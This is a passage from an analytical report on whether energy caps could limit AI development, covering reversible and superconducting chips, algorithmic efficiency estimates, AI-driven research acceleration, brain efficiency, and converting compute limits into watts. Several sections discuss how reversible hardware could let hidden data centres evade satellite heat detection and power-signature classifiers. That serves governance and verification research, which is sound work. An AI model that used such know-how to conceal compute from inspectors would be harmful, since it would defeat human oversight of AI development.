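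In *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) and later in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems*, Hannah Earley, now Vaire's chief technology officer, analyzed whether any design could do better. She found that for a very large reversible machine of volume V that exchanges heat with its surroundings, computing can grow at most as V^(5/6), compared with V^(2/3) for an ordinary machine. Both results follow from the square-root formula if the number of devices grows with the volume and the heat they may give off grows with the surface. A machine with a thousand times the volume could do 316 times the computing if it were reversible and 100 times if it were not, which is a real but modest advantage for such a large machine.

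Individual devices might do better than this. Frank cites calculations by Subhash Pidaparthi and Craig Lent in which a quantum switch gives off exponentially less heat as it slows down. He leaves open whether the equipment driving the switch would cancel the benefit.

### What Vaire has measured

About a dozen research programs have built adiabatic chips since the early 1990s. Many worked as their designers expected, but none led to a commercial product. Most kept their inductors outside the chip, which let researchers test the logic but gave them no way to power a large circuit.

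Vaire built the resonator into its test chip, Ice River, which uses a 22-nanometer process and contains some simple logic, including an adder. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test, the chip used around 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Frank told the magazine that no earlier chip had combined reversible logic with an on-board resonant power supply.

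More detailed figures come from Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarizes an EE Times article. It gives a recovery factor of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for the adder, at 500 megahertz. (A subheading turns the 1.77 into "177 Fold", and the article dates the announcement to March 2025, months before the test that Science News describes.) Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines the recovery factor as the energy the logic uses in a cycle divided by the energy lost as heat. The share recovered is therefore

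1 − 1 / recovery factor

which gives 44 percent for the capacitors and 29 percent for the adder. The adder's figure agrees with the 30 percent in Science News. Before the chip arrived, Vaire's simulations had predicted 50 percent, according to Clarke, in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*. Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that Vaire thought its technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations, but the adder did not get that far.

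The 30 percent figure may also overstate the chip's advantage. Quantum Zeitgeist describes comparing the resonator with a conventional square-wave driver, which tests the power supply more than the whole design. Thornton explains that adiabatic logic charges every node in every cycle, whereas an ordinary node uses switching energy only when its value changes. Only about a tenth of the transistors in a typical chip switch in a given cycle, so an adiabatic circuit with similar capacitance would have to recover roughly 90 percent of its energy to match a well-designed ordinary one. The arithmetic units of a busy AI chip probably switch more often, so they would be easier to beat. A fair test would compare a reversible multiplier with the best conventional one from the same factory, at the same throughput.

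Vaire knew Ice River's logic was not competitive. Earley told Clarke that the team had put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple, and that a second chip would aim to compete on power, performance and area. As of September 2026, Vaire's news listed no such chip, and t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) says more demonstration chips still have to follow. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire is much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it but still has a challenge ahead.

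Vaire's long-term goal is a chip with nearly 4,000 times the energy efficiency of a conventional chip, according to eeNews Europe. Fanatical Futurist (2025) puts that 10 to 15 years away. The number comes from an analysis that Frank presented with Alexander Edwards in a 2023 talk, *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, not from a working chip. Reaching it would mean recovering 99.975 percent of the energy, counting losses in both the logic and the resonator. Under a fixed power cap, getting the whole gain by running chips more slowly would require 16 million times as many chips, so most of the gain would have to come from circuits with less resistance, less leakage and better resonators.

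A 4,000-fold gain wouldn't require breaking the Landauer limit, because it would reduce the heat from each switch in an H100 to between 4 and 13 times that limit. But it would go well beyond the roughly 200-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate is left for conventional chips.

### Designing reversible circuits automatically

Vaire designed Ice River partly by hand, because chip designers have hardly any software for reversible circuits. Mitchell Thornton, an engineer at Southern Methodist University, released a tool called RENESIS in August 2026 to fill part of this gap. It converts an ordinary circuit description into a reversible adiabatic circuit, then looks for changes that reduce the energy it uses. It accepts a change only after checking that the circuit still computes the same function.

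Thornton tested the tool on 20 circuits that he hadn't used in developing it. Extra optimization improved 15 of the 19 for which he reports a result. The median circuit used 9 percent less energy than the tool's default version, which is also a reversible design, so this isn't a saving over an ordinary chip. All the energy figures come from a model that leaves out losses in the power supply. Thornton doesn't expect a general-purpose adiabatic processor. He suggests using adiabatic circuits for the repetitive arithmetic in accelerators and conventional logic for the control.

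### Superconducting circuits and their refrigerators

Ordinary inductors lose too much energy at high frequencies, and DeBenedictis (2026) thinks this stopped the earlier chips. In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis proposes covering a chip with a thin superconducting film, cut into winding wires that serve as inductors. These store energy in the motion of the charge carriers rather than in a magnetic field, so they can sit close together. The logic underneath would still use ordinary transistors.

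DeBenedictis's calculations suggest that one layer of film could power the logic of Horse Ridge, a controller for quantum computers that gives off at most 165 milliwatts of heat. An AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers, and no factory can currently make such a stack. He has simulated the resonator but hasn't built the system.

The film works at 4 kelvins (−269 °C), so a refrigerator has to pump out the remaining heat. Even a perfect refrigerator would use 74 watts to remove one watt of heat, and Frank assumes 1,000 watts for a large real system. Suppose a cold reversible chip gives off a hundredth of the heat of an ordinary chip at room temperature. With the refrigerator, it would use ten times as much electricity. DeBenedictis expects that the cold would allow a supply of 0.4 volts instead of 1, which would cut the energy by another factor of 6. The total would still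 be 1.6 times that of the ordinary chip. The design makes more sense for quantum controllers, which have to be cold anyway.

Superconductors that work at higher temperatures would need less power for cooling. DeBenedictis discusses inductors that work at 77 kelvins, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At that temperature, an ideal refrigerator uses only 2.9 watts to remove each watt of heat, though a real one would use several times as much.

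Other groups replace the transistors as well. Researchers at Yokohama National University have made reversible logic gates from superconducting circuits and confirmed that they work. In simulations at about 10 megahertz, the circuits give off less heat than the Landauer limit for 4 kelvins. Frank's allowance for cooling raises the energy drawn from the wall to as much as 3.8 × 10^-20 joules, or 13 times the limit at room temperature. That is still less than a thousandth of what a switch in an H100 gives off, but the circuits run at less than a hundredth of its speed. Frank compares the technologies by multiplying the energy of an operation by the time it takes. On that measure, the superconducting logic is more than 1,000 times better than the best expected from ordinary transistors, but cooling cancels most of that advantage.

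Refrigeration also reduces the benefit of superconducting memory. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a memory bit that switches using an estimated five times the minimum energy, a claimed million-fold improvement over today's chips. Applying Frank's cooling factor would leave a thousand-fold improvement. However, the device is a low-energy memory, not a reversible computer.

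### Why nobody sells one yet

Running reversible chips slowly to save energy can make computing more expensive. Frank divides the cost of an operation into energy and hardware. Halving a reversible chip's speed halves the energy cost but doubles the hardware cost, because the chip does only half as much work before its owner replaces it. Slowing the chips therefore saves money only if their electricity costs more than the chips themselves. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a 2,300-watt chip uses about $2,000 of electricity a year, while leading AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Reversible chips would reduce the electricity bill, making it even less worthwhile to slow them down.

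Under a power cap, the owner could not buy extra electricity at any ordinary price, so slow reversible chips would be one of the few ways to add computing capacity. The cap could create the market that the technology has lacked.

Frank's answer to the cost problem is that chips could become much cheaper to make. He also calculated what would be needed if leakage matters and the computation needs Bennett's extra steps. To cut the total cost of computing by a factor of N, manufacturers would have to reduce leakage by a factor of about N^2.56 and the cost per device by about N^1.59. A tenfold saving would require 360 times less leakage and devices 39 times cheaper. A thousandfold saving would require factors of 48 million and 59,000. Frank calls that ambitious but doable, which seems optimistic for an industry that expects modest progress in its own roadmap.

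Communication between chips is another difficulty. In the second part of *Engines of Parsimony*, Earley studied machines whose parts run independently and occasionally meet to exchange data. Random jostling makes the parts drift ahead of or behind one another. Bringing them back into step erases the information about how far they had drifted, which gives off heat. If the parts meet even moderately often, the V^(5/6) scaling is lost, though a fixed advantage may remain. Machines that share a clock avoid this source of heat, but the clock signal must reach every part with little distortion, and in an adiabatic chip that signal is also the power supply.

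Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results at every step, and slower chips make each step take longer unless the developer can divide the work among more of them. Answering users' requests, known as inference, is easier to split up. Rodolfo Rosini, Vaire's chief executive, told The Entrepreneurs Network's *Cool Runnings* that the company focuses on inference, not training. If reversible chips arrive, they may therefore weaken a cap on running AI models sooner than a cap on training them.

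Ordinary programs constantly overwrite data, but Vaire doesn't plan to require rewriting them for reversible computing. Its chips would accept normal instructions and use reversible circuits inside. The hardware would still have to clear some data between blocks of work, so the heat saved depends on how much computing each block does per bit it erases. Matrix multiplication does well by this measure because it uses each number many times.

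Reversible computing also has to outperform conventional chips, which have kept improving. In *Introduction to Reversible Computing* (2005), Frank predicted that individual conventional devices would stop improving by about 2015. Progress slowed but didn't stop. At their recent improvement rate of 40 percent a year, conventional AI chips match Ice River's 1.41-fold gain in about a year.

DeBenedictis says the field may be stuck in an "infinite loop", in which each new project gets money, repeats the same demonstration and stops. He thinks investors now accept the risks of leakage, area and speed, and that only a power supply that can run a large chip would break the pattern. He is promoting his own solution, but the dozen or so earlier chips support his point. A convincing advance would be a reversible chip with millions of gates that is more energy-efficient than a commercial accelerator,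 even counting its power supply.

### What an outsider would notice

A reversible data center that used its whole power allowance would give off as much heat as an ordinary one and have about the same total cooling capacity. Epoch AI's method of counting fans would still give a fair estimate of its power, but the data center could do several times more computing with that power.

At 72 chips to a rack, the imaginary site with 400,000 reversible chips would have about 5,600 racks instead of 556. Each would draw about 18 kilowatts, which is little enough for air cooling. Because the chips give off so little heat, the owner could also stack them closely, so the building might not be much bigger. Inspectors inside could count the racks, but a satellite photograph wouldn't show them.

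Hidden sites would be a greater worry. If reversible technology made a whole site ten times as efficient as Nvidia's Rubin site, it could run 350,000 H100-equivalents and stay below the satellites' detection floor of about 10 MW. At a third of their peak speed, they could perform 10^26 8-bit operations in about five days.

The upper limit on computing that inspectors calculate from heat would also be much less useful, because reversible chips have no known maximum efficiency. Inspectors would get a better limit by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed.

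Electrical sensors might also reveal less. An adiabatic circuit charges all its nodes in every cycle, so its power use depends less on the data. Thornton cites engineers who designed such circuits to stop attackers from reading secret keys from a chip's power use. The dip at each training step comes from memory traffic, so it might still appear in the whole server's power use, but researchers would have to retest their classifiers on the new hardware.

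Inspectors who track chips from the factory would have to watch more than the few plants that make today's leading AI chips. The Ice River chip was made with a 22-nanometer process, which is more than a decade old and offered by more manufacturers. Chips from such plants hold fewer transistors, so a developer would need even more of them, and that many deliveries would be hard to hide.

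## Could better algorithms deliver more capability for the same heat?

Better training methods get more capability out of the same electricity, and so far they have improved faster than chips. By the most common estimates, the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year, while the energy efficiency of AI chips rises by about 40 percent. But much of the gain from better methods may go only to developers who train very large models.

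### Measuring an algorithm

An algorithm is more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with fewer operations. Researchers usually measure performance by a model's score on a set of test questions (a benchmark) or by its loss, which is how badly it predicts the next word in unfamiliar text. A method that needs a tenth of the operations gives off a tenth of the heat, if it uses the chips equally well.

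*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) derives a minimum power per unit of intelligence that depends on how much energy the hardware wastes and how much intelligence the algorithm gets from each computation. With a perfect reversible computer, only a better algorithm could lower the power further.

The best-known measurement of algorithmic progress comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports their finding that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over the whole period, efficiency improved roughly 22,000-fold.

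*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this figure with two similar ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was rising about fourfold a year, a halving time of six months. A study of open-model prices implied a threefold rise a year, a halving time of seven and a half months. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the other is about the cost of running models, not training them.

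### Which improvements produced the gain?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to try to explain the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and changed one part of its design or training at a time, such as the optimizer that adjusts its parameters, the normalization of its internal numbers or the way it tracks word order. They measured how much computing each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference.

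The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them suggests that a modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading language-model design before the Transformer appeared in 2017. The measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues then added rough estimates from other studies for three improvements they hadn't tested: better data, better ways of cutting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. That raised the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

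They found a likely explanation when they trained both designs at a range of sizes. To reach a fairly poor loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer. To reach a better one, it needed 29 times as much. The part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of the computing C:

LSTM loss = a × C^(−p)

Transformer loss = b × C^(−q), with q larger than p

Setting the two equal shows that the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − p/q). If the exponents were the same, the advantage would be constant. Gundlach and colleagues project that the advantage grows by about 63 percent a year as training budgets grow 4.1-fold, so a tenfold increase in computing slightly more than doubles it. The smaller changes to the Transformer after 2017 barely affected the exponent.

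The other gain that depends on scale came from a better rule for spending a training budget. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any budget increase into a bigger model. In 2022, the "Chinchilla" study found that the model and its training data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results for small budgets, but the 2020 rule wastes more computing as the budget grows.

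Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers gave a 352-fold gain, the new budgeting rule 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. About 10.4 of those doublings (88 percent) depend on scale.

The total is uncertain because it relies on extrapolating far beyond the experiments. The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training a model of that size takes about 10^17 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the budget used in the extrapolation. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the later figure. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might close some of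 the gap. The finding that the Transformer's lead grows with scale seems more reliable than any specific estimate of that lead.

### What a small developer gains

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms give a total gain of perhaps 20-fold for a model trained with only 10^16 operations. That is less than the 32-fold gain they expect from ten years of Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips. They conclude that limits on computing, including energy limits, might substantially slow algorithmic progress.

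How much algorithmic progress would slow depends on where the limit lies. By their figures, a developer who had been able to use 10^22 operations all along would have got the full 3,360-fold gain by replacing an LSTM with a modern Transformer. A freeze at today's largest scale would therefore still allow big gains from new designs, and would stop only the further gains that existing designs yield as they grow. A limit at a much smaller scale would prevent most of both kinds of gain.

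A limit could also make new designs harder to find, because a method that helps only large models may look useless in a small test. Researchers can still make progress with small models, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set performance as fast as possible. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that each further 1 percent improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. At that price, doubling the speed would take about 70 steps and cost about $175,000, though the price per step would probably rise as researchers used up the easy ideas.

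Small developers appear to have gained a great deal in practice. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the most capable models improved mainly because the computing used to train them grew by a factor of nearly 5,000. Algorithmic improvements shared among developers contributed only a factor of 7.5. But the computing needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Gundlach's results would lead one to expect almost the opposite.

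One likely reason is distillation, where a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. The large model answers many questions, often with its reasoning written out, and the small model learns to produce similar answers, which are much easier to learn from than raw web pages. The small model's training budget also leaves out the computing that went into the large one, so its method looks more efficient than it is. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model from scratch, so their experiments couldn't show this effect.

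Small models have quickly caught up on everyday tasks. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) gave about a million chat and reasoning questions to models that use at most 20 billion parameters for each word. The best such model of 2023 handled 23.2 percent of them successfully, and the best of 2025 handled 71.3 percent. Progress was markedly slower on the hardest reasoning problems. The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from distilling larger models and how much from better data and network designs.

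Distillation also requires a large model for the smaller one to learn from. If a power cap kept every developer at the same scale, nobody could train a bigger teacher model, but developers could still distill smaller models from those trained before the cap.

### Faster estimates from benchmarks

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but people who worry about AI care more about what it can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale by combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. This works because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, so even models with no benchmark in common can be compared through other models.

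They then modeled capability as

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

where k is the benefit of more computing and b is the quality of the algorithm. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family shares one training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

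e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimates behind the average vary widely. The first two Llama families gave factors of 5 and 4, and the third gave 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues also assume that progress is the same at every scale, because they didn't have enough data to test this. They left out distilled models, which are small models that learn directly from larger ones, so distillation doesn't account for the sixfold figure.

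Their results also show that better algorithms alone, with no increase in the computing used for training, added about 0.3 points a year on their capability scale. The most capable models, which also had growing computing budgets, gained 0.55 points a year, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Fixed computing budgets for training would therefore have slowed progress by a little less than half, at least at first.

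*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher rate of between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. For each level of capability, MIRI measured how quickly the smallest amount of computing used to train a model to that level fell. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result comes mainly from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily beat their records. MIRI's figure may still be right about how fast others can catch up with a wasteful leader, but it probably exaggerates how fast the best methods improve.

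| Estimate | Computing it measures | Yearly reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024 | training to a fixed loss | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | the same, with growing budgets | 2.1-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | training to a fixed capability | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | catching up with a given capability | 16- to 60-fold |

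These differences matter greatly for any rule based on computing. If the computing needed fell threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in about four years. At 60-fold a year, the same drop would take less than 14 months. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3- to 60-fold a year and warns that if progress continued, a dangerous model might eventually need only a single consumer graphics chip.

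### Capability per joule

Running a finished model also gives off heat, and the evidence on how much its efficiency has improved is mixed.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better hardware 1.7. The model factor is the rise in the success rate from 23.2 to 71.3 percent. Because the success rate can't exceed 100 percent, this factor could grow by at most another 1.4-fold on the same test. Accuracy per watt also ignores speed, so a chip that draws half the power but takes three times as long looks like an improvement. Accuracy per joule avoids this problem and rose 18-fold, with models again contributing 3.1 and hardware 5.9.

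Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared 86 open models released between July 2024 and August 2026. They kept the chips fully loaded, as a commercial service would, and measured the energy the chips used while the models took seven benchmarks. Scores rose over time, but the energy used per point showed no clear trend on any of the three hardware setups in this comparison. The most efficient models improved on the oldest in the test by factors of 5 to 32, but no model has set a new efficiency record since April 2026.

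The average and the record differ because developers can use efficiency gains to raise scores. Many models now have a "thinking" mode that writes out long chains of reasoning before answering. Yang and Armour found that switching it on raised energy use about 3.7-fold and the overall score by a median of 4.5 points. The gain was small partly because their limit on answer length cut off more answers in thinking mode.

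Under a power cap, record efficiency matters more than average efficiency, because a company short of power could choose the most efficient model available. Many companies could save a lot of energy this way. For example, IBM's Granite-4.2-30b in thinking mode used 27 times as much energy as one of Google's Gemma 4 models and scored slightly lower.

### AI that improves its own algorithms

AI systems already do some of the research that makes AI more efficient. If they did most of it, algorithms might improve faster and faster even in a data center whose power never increased. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, worked out under what conditions this acceleration could happen with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips to run AI researchers.

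In his model, AI helps research along in two ways. Its capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Its efficiency is how much work it gets done per unit of computing on those tasks. Each sets a ceiling on research output:

output ≤ L + X

output ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the number of human researchers, X is the AI's work expressed as an equivalent number of humans, and α is the share of tasks the AI can do. σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61.

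Suppose AI can do 90 percent of the tasks. People still have to do the remaining tenth, so the second ceiling limits research to about 370 times what the humans could do alone, however many AI researchers there are. But if the chips can support only as many AI researchers as there are humans, the first ceiling limits research to twice the human output, however capable the AI is. A runaway therefore requires both ceilings to keep rising fast enough.

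"Fast enough" means that each doubling of research effort must more than double the ceiling, because new ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli estimates this from past growth. AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of

ln 2.5 / ln 2.4 ≈ 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The middle step uses unrounded growth rates. A return above 1 supports a runaway. The return for efficiency is only slightly above 1, while the return for capability is 3.45. He bases the capability figure on METR's measurements of the longest software tasks AI can complete, which have doubled in length about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing used in training.

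All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, and only the capability condition held in another 37 percent. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of a runaway, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and that evidence is thin.

The pace of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs exactly would remove only 24 percent. A runaway occurred in 85 percent of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth.

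The efficiency return depends heavily on which of the estimates above is used. It would be about 2.1 with the sixfold yearly gain from Ho, Denain and colleagues, but about 0.1 with only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found at every scale. Tadepalli's figure is a weighted average of four estimates. He gives half the weight to one based on the price of running open models, because his model depends on how many AI researchers the chips can run, and splits the rest among three estimates of training efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also calls for efficiency estimates at several scales, since existing ones generally assume that scale makes no difference.

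The model leaves out the computing needed to train new AI systems and test research ideas, which a power cap would also restrict. Tadepalli cites work by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who found that extra researchers could make up for a shortage of computing when they counted all research computing, but not when they counted only the largest-scale experiments. If the second result holds, millions of AI researchers would soon have to wait for the same machines, and a runaway would be much less likely than the model suggests.

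The model also leaves out two developments that could instead speed up progress: AI that chooses research directions much better than any human, and AI that takes over research completely.

### The brain's 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than a hundredth of the rated power of one Nvidia Rubin chip. This is the strongest evidence that general intelligence doesn't need a large power supply. A one-megawatt site gives off as much heat as 50,000 brains.

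Nobody knows how many operations a second the brain performs, because it doesn't do arithmetic the way a chip does. One way to estimate the number is to count signals between nerve cells. The brain has perhaps 10^14 to 10^15 connections, and each carries about one signal a second or fewer. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed this and other methods and arrived at a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software.

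At 10^15 operations per second, the brain would perform 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, about seven times as many as Rubin does at peak speed with 8-bit numbers. At 10^17, the brain would be about 660 times as efficient as Rubin, but at 10^13, Rubin would be 15 times as efficient as the brain. The brain's hardware may therefore not be much more efficient than the best chips. With 8-bit numbers, a single H100 already exceeds Carlsmith's middle figure, so if that figure is right, much of what AI still lacks is probably better software.

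The gap is larger for learning. A brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours over 30 years. A training run of 10^26 operations at the efficiency of OpenAI's Abilene site would use about 34 million, some 6,500 times as much. This comparison somewhat overstates the machine's disadvantage, because evolution shaped the brain before birth and a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes.

People also disagree about how close the brain is to physical limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in 2021 that the brain is roughly half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, partly because nerve cells must pump thousands of ions back across their membranes after every signal. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI, argued in 2022 that the brain is close to the practical limit. In his view, it is misleading to compare each signal with the erasure of one bit,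 because a signal does more than erase a bit and must travel reliably along a wire.

Wires also limit chips' efficiency, but the estimated ceiling for ordinary chips, about 1.2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per joule, is still 24 times the brain's efficiency at Carlsmith's middle figure. If the estimates are roughly right, ordinary chips could become more efficient than the brain without reversible computing. If the brain instead performs 10^17 operations a second, it would already be about four times as efficient as the ceiling, and chips would need a different technology or better algorithms to match it.

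The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so no law of physics requires megawatts for general intelligence. We can't infer from this whether or when engineers will match the brain's efficiency with chips. The brain stores information where it processes it, packs its connections in three dimensions and runs very slowly, and nobody knows which of these features matter most. Those 20 watts also support only one person's thinking, so a company whose model serves millions of people at once could still need a large data center, even if each copy used no more power than a brain.

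## What would a cap on power hold back, and for how long?

A cap on power would slow AI developers down, but it wouldn't set a lasting limit on what they can build. If chips and algorithms keep improving at recent rates, a training run that needs 100 megawatts today will need less than 10 megawatts in under two years. If algorithms improve much more slowly, the same reduction will take more than five years.

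### Proposed limits in watts

The best-known proposals set their limits in operations or chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, and inspectors would have to approve any run above 10^22. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. The ban would have covered some models that already existed, including DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of the time, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

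Two other plans would allow far more. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) proposes preventing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people, for at least 20 years. Koopmanschap and Barten list its limits as 10^27 operations in total and a computing speed of 10^19 FLOP/s. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes the same total but a speed of 10^20 FLOP/s.

A limit on operations per second converts directly into watts for a given chip and number format. A site of H100s draws about one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, and each chip performs up to 9.89 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's 100 MW Rubin site performs 7 × 10^18 8-bit operations a second per megawatt. A limit on total operations converts into an amount of energy, so converting it into watts also requires the length of the run. The table spreads each total over a year and assumes that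 the chips average 40 percent of their peak rate.

| Proposed limit | H100 site, 16-bit | Rubin site, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations in a year | 80 kW | 11 kW |
| 10^27 operations in a year | 80 MW | 11 MW |
| 16 H100-equivalents | 16 kW | 4.5 kW |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 10 MW | 1.4 MW |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 100 MW | 14 MW |

The same limit can differ sevenfold in watts depending on the chips and the number format, so a government that turned one of these limits into a legal power cap would have to choose which chips to assume. Number formats are also easy to mix up. Aguirre, for example, equates 10^18 FLOP/s, the speed at which he would require reporting, with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The H100 figure is right for 16-bit numbers, but the B200 figure is right only for 4-bit ones.

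A power cap could roughly reproduce Miotti and Aguirre's limits, which correspond to sites of a megawatt or more. It couldn't reproduce the treaty draft's cluster limit of 16 H100-equivalents, because two Rubin chips exceed that limit while drawing 4.6 kilowatts, less than many home chargers for electric cars.

Aguirre's speed limit also applies to a single AI system while it runs, not to a whole data center. A data center drawing a gigawatt could stay within his rules by running many separate systems, each below 10^20 FLOP/s.

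### Why a power cap doesn't limit the total

A power cap limits how fast a site can compute, but the total also depends on how long the site runs. A 10 MW site holds about 10,000 H100s. At 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, they perform

10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^18 operations a second

and reach 10^24 operations in about three days. Sixteen H100s would need five years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and half the peak rate, which gives 1.2 days and two years.

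Their draft uses these times to set how soon governments must find each cluster. Clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, which could break the limit in about a day, must be registered on the first day. The deadline is day 10 for clusters of 1,000, day 100 for clusters of 100, and the second year for clusters of 16. Below 10,000, each deadline roughly matches the time the cluster would need to reach 10^24 operations.

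Without such a registry, a 10 MW cap would only delay a developer. The H100 site would reach 10^26 operations in under ten months and 10^27 in eight years. With Rubin chips and 8-bit numbers, the same power would allow 10^26 operations in six weeks and 10^27 in less than 14 months. The largest site today, Colossus 2, could perform 10^27 operations in 8-bit numbers in under two weeks at 40 percent of its peak.

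A limit on energy would come closer to limiting total operations. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 700 megawatt-hours on H100s. But a 100 MW site used lawfully to answer users' questions consumes that much in seven hours, so inspectors couldn't tell from the meter whether the operator had also trained a forbidden model.

In practice, a developer wouldn't let one run go on forever, because later chips and methods would overtake it. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, T years away, and has to choose its chips and training method at the start. A run that lasts t years then achieves effective computing in proportion to

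t × e^(g(T − t))

where g is the yearly growth rate of what a watt can do. This is largest when t = 1/g. If chips improve 1.4-fold and algorithms 2.7-fold a year, g is ln 1.4 + ln 2.7 = 1.33, and the best run lasts nine months. If algorithms improve only 1.09-fold a year, the best run lasts 2.4 years. A power cap therefore does limit a single run in practice, to roughly what the site can do in that time. For 10 MW of H100s over nine months, that is a little under 10^26 operations. A developer who could replace the chips partway through would do better.

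### How quickly a cap wears out

Suppose a government finds out that a dangerous capability takes 100 MW to train, and that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW if nobody is hiding them. The cap can work as long as the capability needs more than 10 MW. The number of years until it doesn't is

ln(100 / 10) / (ln h + ln a)

where h is the yearly improvement in operations per joule and a is the yearly reduction in the operations needed. The table uses growth rates from the estimates for chips and algorithms discussed earlier.

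| What improves | Chips, per year | Algorithms, per year | Power needed after 2 years | After 5 years | Years until 10 MW is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, and algorithms at the fast estimate | 1.4 | 6 | 1.4 MW | 0.002 MW | 1.1 |
| Chips, and algorithms at the usual estimate | 1.4 | 2.7 | 7 MW | 0.13 MW | 1.7 |
| Algorithms only | 1 | 2.7 | 14 MW | 0.7 MW | 2.3 |
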